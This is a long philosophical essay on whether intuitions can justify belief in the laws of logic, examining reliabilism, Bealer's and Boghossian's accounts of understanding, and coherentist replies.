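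Hilary Kornblith had made a similar reply, but he thinks Roxanne's conclusion would be justified if she were somehow sensitive to which sources are reliable and reasoned like this only about those. Bondy agrees, but gives the credit to Roxanne and not to the argument, just as the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky would deserve the credit for playing well with a bad stick.

This seems to me the best reply to Vogel, but it depends on grouping Roxanne's reasoning with the fortune-teller's. If we describe her method as "checking this particular gauge against itself", it leads to a true conclusion every time she uses it, because the gauge is reliable.

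### Knowledge that comes too easily

In 2002 Stewart Cohen blamed the result on rejecting a more general principle, that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows it is reliable. This principle is close to premise 3 of the circularity argument, with knowledge in place of justification. Reliabilists reject it, and so does Huemer if he thinks that seemings can give us knowledge before we know anything about how reliable they are. So, it seems, does any foundationalist who lets people start from intuitions without first justifying a principle about them. All of them have to explain why Roxanne can't learn that her gauge is reliable just by looking at it.

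Cohen's principle doesn't require people to know that a source is reliable *before* they learn anything from it. They might gain both kinds of knowledge together, as some coherentists think. If knowledge of reliability had to come first, neither Roxanne nor anyone else could begin acquiring knowledge, which is the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve concluded that we must either allow some knowledge to be easy or have none.

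Thomas Reid's view also seems circular. He thought that we know directly, through a faculty he called common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But we would then have to know that common sense is reliable too, and presumably we would know that through common sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to believing that a guru is reliable simply because he says so, which is even easier than compiling a record of his pronouncements.

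Michael Bergmann accepts that some knowledge is easy in this way and tries to say which epistemic circles do harm. He calls a circle malignant if the person seriously doubts the source or ought to, and benign otherwise. To doubt a source seriously is to suspend judgement about whether it is reliable or to believe that it isn't. The juror who doubts Hank, the witness in Bergmann's courtroom example, is in a malignant circle. Someone who has never had reason to doubt her memory can rely on her memories of its successes.

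Bondy objects that Hank's word is worthless even to people who don't doubt him. If a trusting man asks Hank, a stranger, the way to the courthouse, and Hank adds that he is good at giving directions, the man has no more reason to trust him than before. Kevin deLaplante and David Alexander reply that if Hank had said he was bad at giving directions, the man would have had a reason to trust him less, so Hank's saying that he is good at it should count for something.

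They have a point, but it makes little difference. Suppose Hank is one of 100 people, of whom 80 give good directions and say so. Of the other 20, 18 also say they give good directions, and 2 admit they don't. Before Hank speaks, the chance that he is reliable is 80 per cent. Once he has vouched for himself, it is 80 out of 98, or just under 82 per cent.

Roxanne is a harder case for Bergmann because she knows nothing about her gauge but doesn't doubt it. If he says that she *ought* to doubt it, he needs to explain why she should doubt a gauge she has never checked when we needn't doubt our eyes or our intuitions until something goes wrong.

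His distinction also has a consequence that Bondy finds puzzling. A sceptic who seriously doubts his faculties can't regain justification by using them, but he could if he became less reflective and stopped worrying. The same applies to intuition. A person who has never wondered about her intuitions may be in a benign circle. The person who needs a principle is someone who knows about Russell's paradox and has suspended judgement about whether her intuitions about infinite sets are reliable, and she can't use those intuitions to reassure herself.

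### The reliable clairvoyant

BonJour raised a different objection to reliabilism in 1980. He imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power, or for thinking that such a power is possible. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, for no reason he can identify, that the President is in New York City, and he is right. Since a reliable process produced the belief, Goldman's first principle implies that it is justified.

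BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in his belief about where the President is, for reasons that Beddor (2026) sets out in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*. Norman may believe that he is clairvoyant, but he has no grounds for this, so he can't reasonably base anything on it. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, he should wonder how he could possibly know where the President is, and drop that belief.

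We can make up a similar case about necessary truths. A woman with no training in mathematics looks at ten-digit numbers, and some of them strike her as prime. She is always right, but she has never checked and has never heard of anyone who can do this. If Norman isn't justified, she doesn't seem to be either. In that case, a foundationalist can't say that intuitions about the laws of logic justify beliefs simply because they are reliable.

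Goldman later suggested that we judge such cases using mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on what we know of their track records. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception, so we count Norman's belief as unjustified even when somebody tells us that his power is reliable. This may well explain our reaction, but it is less useful for logic, where assessing any track record already relies on the laws in question.

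Jack Lyons thinks that Norman's belief isn't justified because his power has the wrong origin. For Lyons, a belief that isn't inferred from other beliefs must come from a system that developed through learning within innate limits, as eyesight did. Norman's clairvoyance sounds more like the result of an accident or a surgeon's prank. In support, Lyons describes a being whose species evolved clairvoyance and uses it as we use our eyes, and this being does seem justified. But Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines that the being has a cousin who was born without the power and acquired an even better one an hour later, when she was exposed to radioactive waste.

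A simpler reply, which Goldman mentioned in 1986, is that Norman has a defeater. He presumably knows that people can't normally tell where a distant stranger is without any information, and he has no reason to think he is different. The woman who recognises primes knows something similar about ten-digit numbers. Nobody has a comparable reason to doubt that everything is identical to itself. If this explanation is right, a reliabilist can keep Goldman's principles and disagree with him only about which beliefs have defeaters. Some people will still feel that Norman needs a positive reason, and a foundationalist who agrees will have to require one for logic too.

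The opposite objection is that a belief can be justified even when its source is unreliable. Beddor describes Renée, whose experiences are all illusions produced by a demon. When she seems to see a coffee cup, it would be odd to tell her that she ought not to believe it is there. The logician who accepted naive comprehension in 1895 may have been in a similar position. Some reliabilists answer that such people are blameless but not justified, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because the speedometer reads too low. Others judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions, without demons. This may help with Renée, but logicians considered naive comprehension in normal conditions.

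### A method that can't go wrong

Necessary truths raise a special problem for anyone who measures justification by reliability. Suppose a man believes that everything is identical to itself because his parrot squawks "Everything is identical to itself", the only sentence it ever squawks. Since that sentence couldn't be false, his method is perfectly reliable and would be in any other circumstances. But the parrot's squawk gives him no reason to believe a law of logic.

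Some philosophers' tests for knowledge don't exclude the parrot either. Robert Nozick required that if the belief had been false, the person would not have held it by the same method. The law of identity could not be false, so the man could not believe it falsely. Others require the belief to be true in all similar situations in which the person forms it in the same way. The man's belief passes this test too, because a necessary truth is true in every situation.

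The natural reply is that his method is really "believing what a parrot squawks", which is a poor method because a parrot could as easily have learned to squawk that the Moon is made of cheese. The reply is sensible, but it means we can't tell how reliable a method is until we have decided how to describe it.

This is an instance of the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against all reliabilists. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. He used his senses, his eyesight and his ability to recognise maples in sunlight, and each may have a different rate of success.

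### Scoring the obvious

The problem affects exactly the intuitions that foundationalists want to separate. Here are eight principles that have seemed obvious to people who thought about them. By the usual standards of logicians and mathematicians, the first six are true and the last two are false:

1. Everything is identical to itself.
2. Nothing is both so and not so.
3. If P and Q are both true, then P is true.
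4. Two and two are four.
5. If one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third.
6. Adding one to a whole number gives a larger number.
7. For every condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it.
8. There is a set of all the ordinals.

How reliable is the method by which someone came to believe the second principle, or the seventh?

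| Description of the method | Principles it covers | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing what seems obvious | 1 to 8 | 6 of 8 | 75 per cent |
| Believing what seems obvious about logic and whole numbers | 1 to 6 | 6 of 6 | 100 per cent |
| Believing what seems obvious about which sets exist | 7 and 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 per cent |

On the first description, non-contradiction and naive comprehension come from the same method, so either both beliefs are justified or neither is, depending on whether 75 per cent is good enough. On the other two, only the belief in non-contradiction is justified. A foundationalist may want this result, but she needs a reason to draw the line there. Frege wouldn't have done so, since he hoped to derive arithmetic from principles about logic and collections together. We find it natural to treat sets separately mainly because we know that the false principles are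 about sets.

James Beebe's general rule for choosing a description is to start with everyone who uses the same mental procedure and keep dividing the cases until no further division would change the success rate. Applied to the eight principles, the rule separates the last two from the rest. But unless something limits which divisions count, we can always separate the true beliefs from the false ones. Every group would then score 100 or 0 per cent, and "reliable" would just mean "true". Jeroen Dutant and Erik Olsson made this objection, and Lyons has since tried to avoid it by defining a process by the exact procedure the mind carries out and the factors that affect its performance, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. For intuitions, psychologists would have to find out whether we use the same procedure to think about identity and sets. If we do, the score would be 75 per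 cent.

Olsson would rely instead on how people ordinarily describe ways of reaching beliefs. In a study from the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to name objects, and at least 530 of 540 answers were words of medium generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they largely agreed about how the characters had done so. They also tended to count a belief as justified when they thought the way of reaching it was reliable. This helps with Smith, since nearly everybody would say that he saw the tree. But if we asked how a logician came to believe either non-contradiction or naive comprehension, people would probably say that she thought about it and found it obvious, which puts the two beliefs back in the same group.

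Goldman doubts that we need a unique description. In his example, Geraldine practises basketball and sinks more than 80 per cent of her shots. Her friend Henry can tell that she has a reliable technique without knowing what it is. This seems true, and it shows that the generality problem isn't unique to theories of justification. But Henry can see the ball go through the hoop, whereas nobody can observe which principles about sets are true.

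We also need intuition to mark the eight principles true or false. We count the seventh as false because we accept the second, and Priest would mark both the seventh and its refutation differently. Most people would mark the fourth true because it is obvious, or because they can prove it from other things that are obvious. So we can't infer from a score of 75 or 100 per cent that our intuitions are reliable unless we have already relied on some of them.

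### What reliabilism offers the person who asks

A critic may complain that reliabilists have only replaced one question with another, since we can't tell whether our intuitions are reliable. Beddor answers a similar complaint about eyesight. If reliabilism is true, a sceptic who says that nobody *could* be justified, whatever the world is like, is mistaken, because people are justified in any world where their sources are reliable. In a sense, we can also tell that our sources are reliable, because our belief that they are is justified if it too comes from a reliable process.

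Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, describes the difficulty by distinguishing between satisfying a principle of justification and discharging it. A belief satisfies Goldman's first principle if it comes from a reliable process. To discharge the principle, as I understand the distinction, a person also has to establish that her belief satisfies it. A child who believes that two and two are four only needs to satisfy the principle. Someone who wants to know whether to keep trusting an intuition is trying to discharge it, and he can't do that just by learning that satisfying it is enough for justification.

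Suppose someone asks a reliabilist whether to trust his intuition that nothing is both so and not so. She can tell him that he is justified in believing it if intuitions of that kind are mostly true. She can tell a guru's followers the same about their intuition that the Moon is hollow. Her answers have different consequences only because the Moon isn't hollow and the law of non-contradiction, as nearly everyone believes, is true.

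Reliabilists needn't be troubled by this, since they set out to say what justification is, not how to detect it. A person can understand what it means for a thermometer to be accurate without knowing whether his own is. If he can't compare it with another, he might at least learn how it works and why mercury rises as it warms. A foundationalist who wants to help him assess his intuitions needs a similar explanation of why they would be right about identity and wrong about sets.

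## Understanding as the explanation of reliability

We can explain why eyesight mostly gets things right. Light bounces off a cup, enters the eye and causes changes in the brain, so we would have had a different experience if the cup hadn't been there. No such explanation seems possible for the intuition that two and two are four. Most philosophers think that numbers and logical laws, such as the law of non-contradiction, don't cause anything.

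### The challenge of Benacerraf and Field

Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for mathematics in 1973, and Hartry Field sharpened it in 1989. As Dogramaci puts Field's point in *Apriority*, if you think nothing explains why your beliefs about a subject are reliable, you are rationally obliged to give them up. Suppose a man in Cardiff has firm beliefs about what a family in a Peruvian village eats for breakfast each day. If he came to think that nothing connected his beliefs with the village, he should give them up, however obvious they seemed to him.

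Since two and two couldn't have made five, a person who believes they make four will never be wrong, but this doesn't explain why people believe it and not something false. The challenge applies to reliabilists and also to foundationalists who think that a seeming is enough to justify a belief. These foundationalists accept that defeaters can remove the justification, and a good reason to think that our intuitions about logic are right only by luck would be a defeater.

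Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, answers with an evolutionary sketch. Our ancestors would have benefited from being able to think about what follows from what, and then from being mostly right about it. If they reached these judgements by intuition, evolution would have favoured fairly reliable intuitions. Boghossian offers this sketch only to show that a scientifically respectable explanation is possible.

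The sketch fits the record quite well. Someone who thought that a leopard both was and wasn't in the tree might have been killed, whereas believing that there is a set for every condition wouldn't have harmed our ancestors. But for the same reason, the sketch supports the laws of logic only for the sorts of things our ancestors dealt with. We can't use it to decide whether Russell's set is an exception to non-contradiction, as Graham Priest thinks.

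### The telepathic guesser

Bealer wants to explain why intuitions are evidence as well as why they happen to be reliable. He uses an example to show that a source can be reliable without providing evidence.

Imagine a creature who guesses that the answer to certain very hard mathematical questions is yes. On a distant planet, much cleverer beings have proved many theorems. By a law of nature, they make the creature guess that a statement is true exactly when it is one of their theorems. The creature has never heard of them, and nobody on his own planet could ever work out the answers. His guesses are always right, and this is no accident. But when he guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, he seems to have no evidence for it.

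Evolution wouldn't change this. Bealer asks us to suppose that the ability to guess correctly helped the creature's species survive, without anybody noticing. The creature would still be guessing. So Boghossian's sketch may answer Field, but it can't be the whole reason intuitions count as evidence.

The example may owe some of its force to the word "guess". If the distant beings made each theorem seem obviously true to the creature, it would be less clear that he had no reason to believe it. Bealer would presumably still say that the creature's seemings are connected to the truth in the wrong way, since the laws of nature could have been different and the beings could have sent him falsehoods.

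Bealer therefore requires a necessary connection. On his view, modal reliabilism, a source provides basic evidence if and only if the following is necessarily true for some sufficiently good level of intelligence, attention, memory and so on: if people at that level worked the source's results into a theory, most of those results would be correct according to the theory. Bealer thinks that people come close to these conditions when they consider fairly elementary questions, and that by working together over a very long time they can come close enough to answer various central questions of philosophy.

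This allows for mistakes such as naive comprehension. The principle seems true, but someone who tries to build a theory from her intuitions about sets and logic will run into Russell's contradiction, and she may end up with a theory on which the principle is false. Bealer does rule out that a good enough thinker's intuitions could mislead her most of the time, even after she had worked through them.

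The teaching handout *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007) asks what counts as working results into a theory. If any theory will do, a bad one could lead people to misjudge results from a good source. If it has to be the right theory, or the simplest one that explains the results, people will need reasoning and intuition to find it. The definition would then assume that reasoning and intuition are good guides before anyone had used the definition to test them.

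### The multigon

Bealer still has to explain why intuition would have this connection with the truth. He answers that the connection comes from what it takes to understand a concept.

People can have a concept in a weak sense without fully understanding it. In an example from Tyler Burge, a man worries that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has beliefs about arthritis, but he doesn't realise that it affects only joints. To show what full understanding involves, Bealer imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", in her private journal. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with a thousand sides, but has never considered triangles or rectangles. One day she wonders whether a triangle could be a multigon.

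Suppose her word "multigon" stands for either the property of being a closed figure with straight sides or the property of being such a figure with at least five sides. (Bealer's dictionary gives both as meanings of "polygon".) Bealer thinks that if it stands for the first, it will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon, and if it stands for the second, it will seem to her that it can't. If she were attentive and intelligent and her intuition were still wrong, we would have to say that she never had a definite concept.

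Bealer generalises from this. He thinks a person fully understands a concept only if she could, in good enough conditions, use her intuitions to settle correctly what it applies to. Her verdict must also be stable, meaning that no further improvement in her intelligence or stock of concepts would overturn it. He makes an exception for concepts like water, since nobody could discover by intuition that water is H2O, but he thinks most of the central concepts of logic, mathematics and philosophy are not like this.

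If Bealer is right, he has an answer to Benacerraf and Field. Being right about multigons, at least in good conditions, is part of having the concept of a multigon. The woman's success is therefore not a coincidence, and explaining it doesn't require triangles to have any effect on her mind.

The example is convincing partly because only her use of the word seems to settle which figures are multigons. Sets seem different. Whether there is a set for every condition depends on which sets exist, and a person can't bring a set into existence by having a concept of it. Bealer's account also doesn't resolve disputes. Priest has thought for decades about the same intuitions as other logicians and still accepts naive comprehension. Bealer has to say that one side doesn't fully understand "set" or "not", or hasn't yet thought well enough, but his account gives us no way to determine which side it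 is.

### Sosa's competence

Ernest Sosa also appeals to understanding, but without imagining ideal thinkers. As Boghossian explains it, Sosa holds that an intuition justifies a belief only if it comes from a competence to tell whether a claim is true just by understanding it. This excludes the gambler's intuition, since understanding "red" and "next" doesn't make it seem that red is due.

Sosa's account would make reliable intuitions much less mysterious. A person would need contact only with information already stored in her own concepts, not with numbers themselves. Boghossian objects that Sosa doesn't explain why we should expect to find the relevant facts in our concepts. Even the claim that all squares have four sides is about squares, not about our concept of a square.

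Boghossian's other objection uses BonJour's example that nothing can be red and green all over. Someone could have the concept of red without the concept of green, so the concept of red can't contain the information that red excludes green, and the same is true of the concept of green. Having both concepts seems to be just having each of them, so people seem to need some further insight to see that the colours exclude each other. Sosa could reply that nobody has the concept of red without understanding it as one of a range of colours that exclude each other. This reply has some force, but it would be harder to defend for claims such as "it is wrong to hurt babies for fun".

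### The rules for "if"

Boghossian once hoped to explain our knowledge of logic without appealing to intuition. His most developed attempt is in Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, the record of their 2003 debate. In his example, he knows that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and he sees from the calendar that today is the 20th. He concludes that she is playing there today, and asks what makes this conclusion reasonable.

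An inference can be unjustified even if it can't lead from truth to falsehood. Someone who concludes, for any three positive whole numbers, that the fifth powers of the first two don't add up to the fifth power of the third will never be wrong. But the conclusion is unjustified if they don't know of a proof. Boghossian also can't rely on an insight that *modus ponens* is valid because, as he objected to BonJour, he would need much the same rule to apply that insight. So he thinks that some reasoning has to be blameless even though it is "blind", meaning that the person has no reason to offer for the rule.

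He explains this by saying that being disposed to reason by *modus ponens* is part of having the concept "if". Nobody could think "if P then Q" without already being disposed to follow the rule, so we can't reasonably blame anyone for following it before they have a reason to trust it.

This also suggests an answer to Benacerraf and Field, which Dogramaci describes. Perhaps when we learn a word like "and", we implicitly decide that it will mean whatever makes certain inferences safe. Then the inferences would be safe because the word's meaning depends on them.

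### Tonk and flurg

The logician Arthur Prior made fun of this idea in 1960 by inventing a word, "tonk", with two rules:

- From "A", infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer "B".

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". So from "today is Tuesday" we can infer "today is Tuesday tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the Moon is made of cheese". If having a concept always entitled people to follow its rules, anybody could become entitled to believe anything by learning to use "tonk".

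Nuel Belnap replied that "tonk" doesn't mean anything. Suppose that "A" is true and "B" is false. The first rule is safe only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second is safe only if it is false, so no meaning could make both rules safe. This seems right, but it shows that people can follow rules for a word without realising that no meaning fits them. The rules for "set" before 1901 let mathematicians go from "this meets the condition" to "this belongs to the set of things that meet the condition", and back again. These rules look as harmless as the rules for "and". Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, think that "naive set" probably does express a concept, because we say that the first set theorists had beliefs about such sets. If so, someone can have a concept whose rules are inconsistent.

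Boghossian's own example shows that safe rules aren't enough either. He introduces the word "flurg" with two rules. One lets us infer that any elliptic equation is flurg, and the other that anything flurg corresponds to a modular form, a quite different sort of mathematical object. Anyone who follows these rules will believe that every elliptic equation corresponds to a modular form. This is true, but mathematicians proved it in full only in 1999. Schechter and Enoch remark that mathematics would be much easier if people could justify this belief by inventing a word.

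Boghossian thinks that the concept of flurg is genuine but defective, because nobody can have it without taking a side on an open question. A responsible mathematician would have hedged by saying that *if* all elliptic equations have a property that guarantees a matching modular form, she will call it "flurg". People who doubted the connection could then use the word too. But nobody can introduce "if" in this way, because the hedge itself uses "if". Boghossian concludes that we may use "if" without a hedge and reason with it by *modus ponens*.

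This does better than the other marks of a rational intuition at excluding naive comprehension. A logician in 1895 could have asked whether the concept of a set can be hedged, and found that it can. She could have said that if, for each condition, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it, she will call such collections "sets". She didn't need to know about Russell's paradox to see that this was safer.

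But the proposal may not cover the laws that foundationalists most want to defend. The hedge Boghossian gives for "flurg" uses "if", "and", "there is" and talk of properties. It doesn't use "not" or "is identical to", and he says he has no systematic account of which logical words people need before they can hedge. If we could hedge "not" too, responsible people would leave it open whether anything excludes its opposite in every case, which is the question Priest raises. A foundationalist might reply that we can't suppose anything without ruling something out. But Priest can rule things out by rejecting them, without agreeing that "not" always does so.

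Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, raises a different problem: someone can be blameless in believing something without having a reason to believe it. Someone brought up to trust a faulty rule, with no way of discovering the fault, may be blameless too. Schechter and Enoch argue that Boghossian has to add principles that aren't about meaning to get from meaning to justification. One is that we can't blame people for what they couldn't avoid, and another is that blameless ways of reasoning are justified. His argument rests mostly on these principles, and it is hard to see what supports them except that they seem right.

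### Competent speakers who refuse

Timothy Williamson denies that having a concept requires accepting any particular inference. He imagines an expert who, because of a sophisticated theory, comes to reject even sentences like "If Mary ate the apple and the pear, then Mary ate the apple". Accepting such sentences is the best candidate for a requirement on understanding "and". Yet she still speaks English as well as anybody, and it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't know what "and" means.

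There are real cases for other words, such as "if". Vann McGee argued in 1985 that *modus ponens* has exceptions. Before the 1980 American election, the polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won and it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. Yet it wasn't reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, since Carter was much more likely to. Most logicians think that something other than *modus ponens* has gone wrong here, but nobody thinks that McGee doesn't understand "if".

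In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), Boghossian replies that understanding "and" requires only that a person find such inferences compelling when considering them in isolation. Williamson's expert can still find them compelling and reject them because of her theory, just as people reject naive comprehension. Williamson then asks us to imagine that her refusal has become second nature, so that she no longer finds the inferences compelling and has even forgotten her reasons for rejecting them. Boghossian thinks it is then no longer plausible that she means what we mean by "and". If a child refused to conclude that Mary ate the apple, and could give no reason, we wouldn't say that the child had learned the word.

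The comparison with the child is persuasive, but people can forget their reasons for many beliefs without losing the concepts involved. Wright suggests that Boghossian didn't need to claim so much. On his view, understanding a concept is knowing how to use it properly, and someone can know this without being disposed to use it that way, just as a person can know the rules of chess and refuse to castle. Speakers should follow the accepted use unless they have a reason not to, so those who do are blameless. This avoids Williamson's objection, but it makes our right to use *modus ponens* depend on what we owe to other speakers, and people can owe it to each other to follow a practice that sometimes leads to error.

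Priest is a competent speaker too, yet he denies that the truth of "not P" always excludes the truth of "P". If he and his critics both understand "not", understanding it can't be enough to settle which of them is right. If one of them doesn't, we need some way of finding out which one.

### Boghossian's return to intuition

In the 2020 paper, Boghossian says his fear of intuitions was "futile and misguided". He still thinks understanding alone justifies some beliefs, but he no longer thinks it can replace intuition.

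One of Boghossian's reasons comes from Gettier cases, such as the story of Bob, who is right only by luck that Jill drives an American car. It simply strikes philosophers that Bob doesn't *know* this. They aren't deducing it from a definition of knowledge, since the definition most of them had, justified true belief, implies that he does know. So if their understanding of "know" justifies the judgement, Boghossian thinks it must do so by giving them an intuition.

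Boghossian's main reason concerns claims about what people ought to do or think. Suppose a man's concept of wrongness includes the idea that it is wrong to ignore pain he could easily relieve. We can still ask whether this is the *correct* concept of wrongness, the one that picks out the acts that really deserve disapproval. It would make no sense to ask the same about a concept of quadrilateral on which quadrilaterals have four sides. He concludes that understanding moral concepts doesn't by itself tell us which acts are wrong, and that we need intuitions which don't get their authority from understanding. He thinks the same probably applies to concepts such as justified belief.

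If he is right, a foundationalist can't use understanding to justify the principle she needs, which says that intuitions with a certain mark give justification. However well she understood the word "justification", it would still make sense to ask whether such intuitions deserve trust. She would have to answer by intuition, and her understanding couldn't explain why that intuition was reliable.

Wright therefore thinks the important question is how this further faculty is supposed to work. Boghossian says that showing how intellectual seemings can justify beliefs is a huge task, which he leaves for another occasion. Until someone does it, Benacerraf and Field's challenge applies to the intuitions the foundationalist needs for her principle.

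### Whether the circle is gone

Even if Boghossian is wrong about this and fully understanding a concept always makes a person's intuitions about it mostly true, the foundationalist still has to show that this is so and that she fully understands the concepts she is using.

Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, says that no experiment could confirm or refute the connection between intuition and truth, and that the defence of it is philosophical, "ultimately resting on intuitions". To accept the lesson of the multigon example, for instance, we have to find it obvious that a woman whose intuitions went the wrong way wouldn't really have had a definite concept. By the theory's own standard, that intuition counts as evidence only if we are close to fully understanding what it is to have a concept. The handout likewise argues that Bealer's arguments depend on the intuitions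 he has now, so he needs to understand the concepts well enough now, not just in some ideal future.

A circle like this can be useful. Scientists use their eyes to study eyes, and they have learned why a stick looks bent in water and why each eye has a blind spot. They can also predict when such errors will occur. A theory of understanding would be valuable if it did the same for intuition. But when an intuition turns out to be false, the theories of Bealer and Sosa mostly let us say afterwards that the person didn't fully understand the concept or hadn't thought well enough. A fortune-teller could just as easily say that people who see truths in her ball are attuned to it, and that anyone who sees a falsehood wasn't. Boghossian does give a warning in advance, by advising us to hedge, though his advice may apply to "not" as well as to "set".

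The theory is more useful against Benacerraf and Field, who start from beliefs that mathematicians and logicians already hold and argue that we should give them up because nothing could explain their reliability. To answer them, a foundationalist need only describe a believable way in which we could have come to be right, not prove that our intuitions are reliable. She may use her intuitions to do this, because the challenge is supposed to show that she should stop trusting them. The account of multigons describes such a way for concepts whose application depends on how we use them. It is much less clear that it does so for sets, or for the claim that nothing whatever is both so and not so.

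## Coherentism: justification by fit with other beliefs

Coherentists think foundationalists go wrong by examining intuitions separately for apparent necessity, a reliable source or full understanding. They hold that no belief is basic, and that it is reasonable to trust an intuition when its content fits well with everything else one believes. They therefore reject the part of premise 4 that treats dependence on other beliefs as a defect.

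### Justifying beliefs together

One objection to coherentism is that it seems to permit circular reasoning. A man who infers that his neighbour moved the fence from her dishonesty, and infers her dishonesty from her moving the fence, has given nobody a reason to believe either. In 1985 BonJour, then a coherentist about empirical knowledge, avoided this problem by denying that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, he thought that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified only as part of a coherent system.

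The entry illustrates coherence with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, so they fail A. C. Ewing's strict 1934 definition, which requires each member of a coherent set to follow from the rest. They meet C. I. Lewis's looser definition, which requires only that the rest make each member more probable. On BonJour's account, a coherent system has to be consistent, and it becomes more coherent as more of its beliefs support one another. It becomes less coherent if it falls into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies.

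Coherentists can assess many intuitions sensibly without a special mark to identify the rational ones. The gambler's certainty about red conflicts with what he believes about roulette wheels, and naive comprehension conflicts with the logic that most people use elsewhere.

But incompatible sets of beliefs can each be coherent, just as two detective novels can give coherent accounts of the same crime with different murderers. Coherentists usually answer that a justified system must also include beliefs that come from experience, such as those people form spontaneously when they look around. For logic, the obvious counterpart would be beliefs that come from intuition. If such beliefs have some credibility apart from their fit with other beliefs, the theory is a weak kind of foundationalism, in which coherence adds to the justification that some beliefs already have.

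### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman applied a similar idea to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He thought that people justify both rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by adjusting each to fit the other. John Rawls later called this method reflective equilibrium, and Cummins criticised it. Goodman admitted that the method is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

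For example, it seems that if C follows on the supposition that A, it should still follow on the supposition that A and B. But this rule lets us infer "if I soak this match in water and strike it, it will light" from "if I strike this match, it will light". Most people would rather restrict the rule than accept that inference.

Sometimes people give up the inference instead. Many people think that "some roses fade quickly" follows from "all roses are flowers" and "some flowers fade quickly". But the same pattern leads from "all cats are animals" and "some animals are dogs" to the false conclusion that "some cats are dogs". After seeing this, people usually give up the inference about roses, although its conclusion may well be true.

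Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, explains why this has to be more than a description of how people reason. He imagines that chess survives a nuclear war but every copy of the rules is lost. A theorist could work out the rules by watching the players, but it would make little sense for her to tell them they were all moving the knight wrongly. But logicians do sometimes tell people that a common way of reasoning is wrong. Wright thinks they can do this because we also have impressions of which steps are valid, and we gradually revise these impressions and logical theory in light of each other.

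Goodman's method needs intuitions to work on, and it gives different results to people who start with different intuitions or weight them differently. Someone who keeps naive comprehension and restricts the rules of logic, as Priest does, can bring his beliefs into balance just as a traditional logician can.

### Quine's web

Quine extended this kind of adjustment to everything we believe. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he compared our beliefs to a field of force that touches experience only at its edges, and he later used the image of a web. Beliefs about what we see are near the edge and logic is near the centre. If an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we can change a scientific theory, decide that we were hallucinating, or even change our logic. Quine concluded that "no statement is immune to revision", and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the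 law of excluded middle.

Hilary Putnam made a similar proposal in 1969 about a different law, which says, for example, that if I am at home and it is either raining or dry, then either I am at home and it is raining, or I am at home and it is dry. Putnam suggested that this inference might fail for quantum phenomena.

On Quine's view, successful science also supports logic. Boghossian and Wright (2023), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, illustrate this with swans. Each white swan supports "all swans are white". It also supports "if all swans are white, this swan is white", which is part of the same successful theory but much harder to give up. If Quine is right, the laws of identity and non-contradiction are neither basic nor a priori.

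Wright objects that this makes it irrelevant how obvious a law seems. On this view, someone who thinks about modus ponens for the first time and finds it obviously valid has made no progress towards knowing that it is. Wright and Boghossian add that we use logic to reason about situations in which the laws of physics are different. It is hard to see why the success of a theory about the actual world should make us confident about those situations.

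A Quinean can answer that both objections assume the traditional picture of logic. On this view, a law seems obvious because we have relied on it for so long, and we treat it as necessary because we can hardly reason without it. This is a possible explanation, but it makes the intuition merely psychological, so only the law's place in the web of beliefs can justify it.

### A test that includes the law

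The law of non-contradiction poses a special difficulty for anyone who justifies beliefs by their coherence. Lander University's *Reading for Philosophical Inquiry* reproduces a passage from 1912 in which Russell considers two claims, "this tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech". They don't cohere, because the law of non-contradiction excludes their both being true. If we supposed that the law was false, Russell says, nothing would be incoherent with anything else. He concludes that the laws of logic provide the framework for the test and "cannot be established by this test". He was criticising the theory that truth itself consists in coherence, but his objection applies equally to justification:

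1. A belief is justified if it belongs to a coherent system.
2. A system is coherent only if it is consistent.
3. Inconsistency is a fault only if contradictions aren't true.
4. So anyone who uses coherence to test the law of non-contradiction already relies on it.

Lewis's looser definition, on which a belief coheres with others if they make it more probable, doesn't avoid the problem. Standard probability theory gives every truth of logic a probability of one, which nothing can raise, so no other belief can support the law of non-contradiction in Lewis's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases uninteresting because they aren't a significant part of what anyone believes, but they are the most important cases for a foundationalist worried about the laws of logic.

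A holist can reply that she compares whole systems of belief rather than testing beliefs one by one. Each system has its own logic and standards, and she asks which is best overall. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who must repair their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others.

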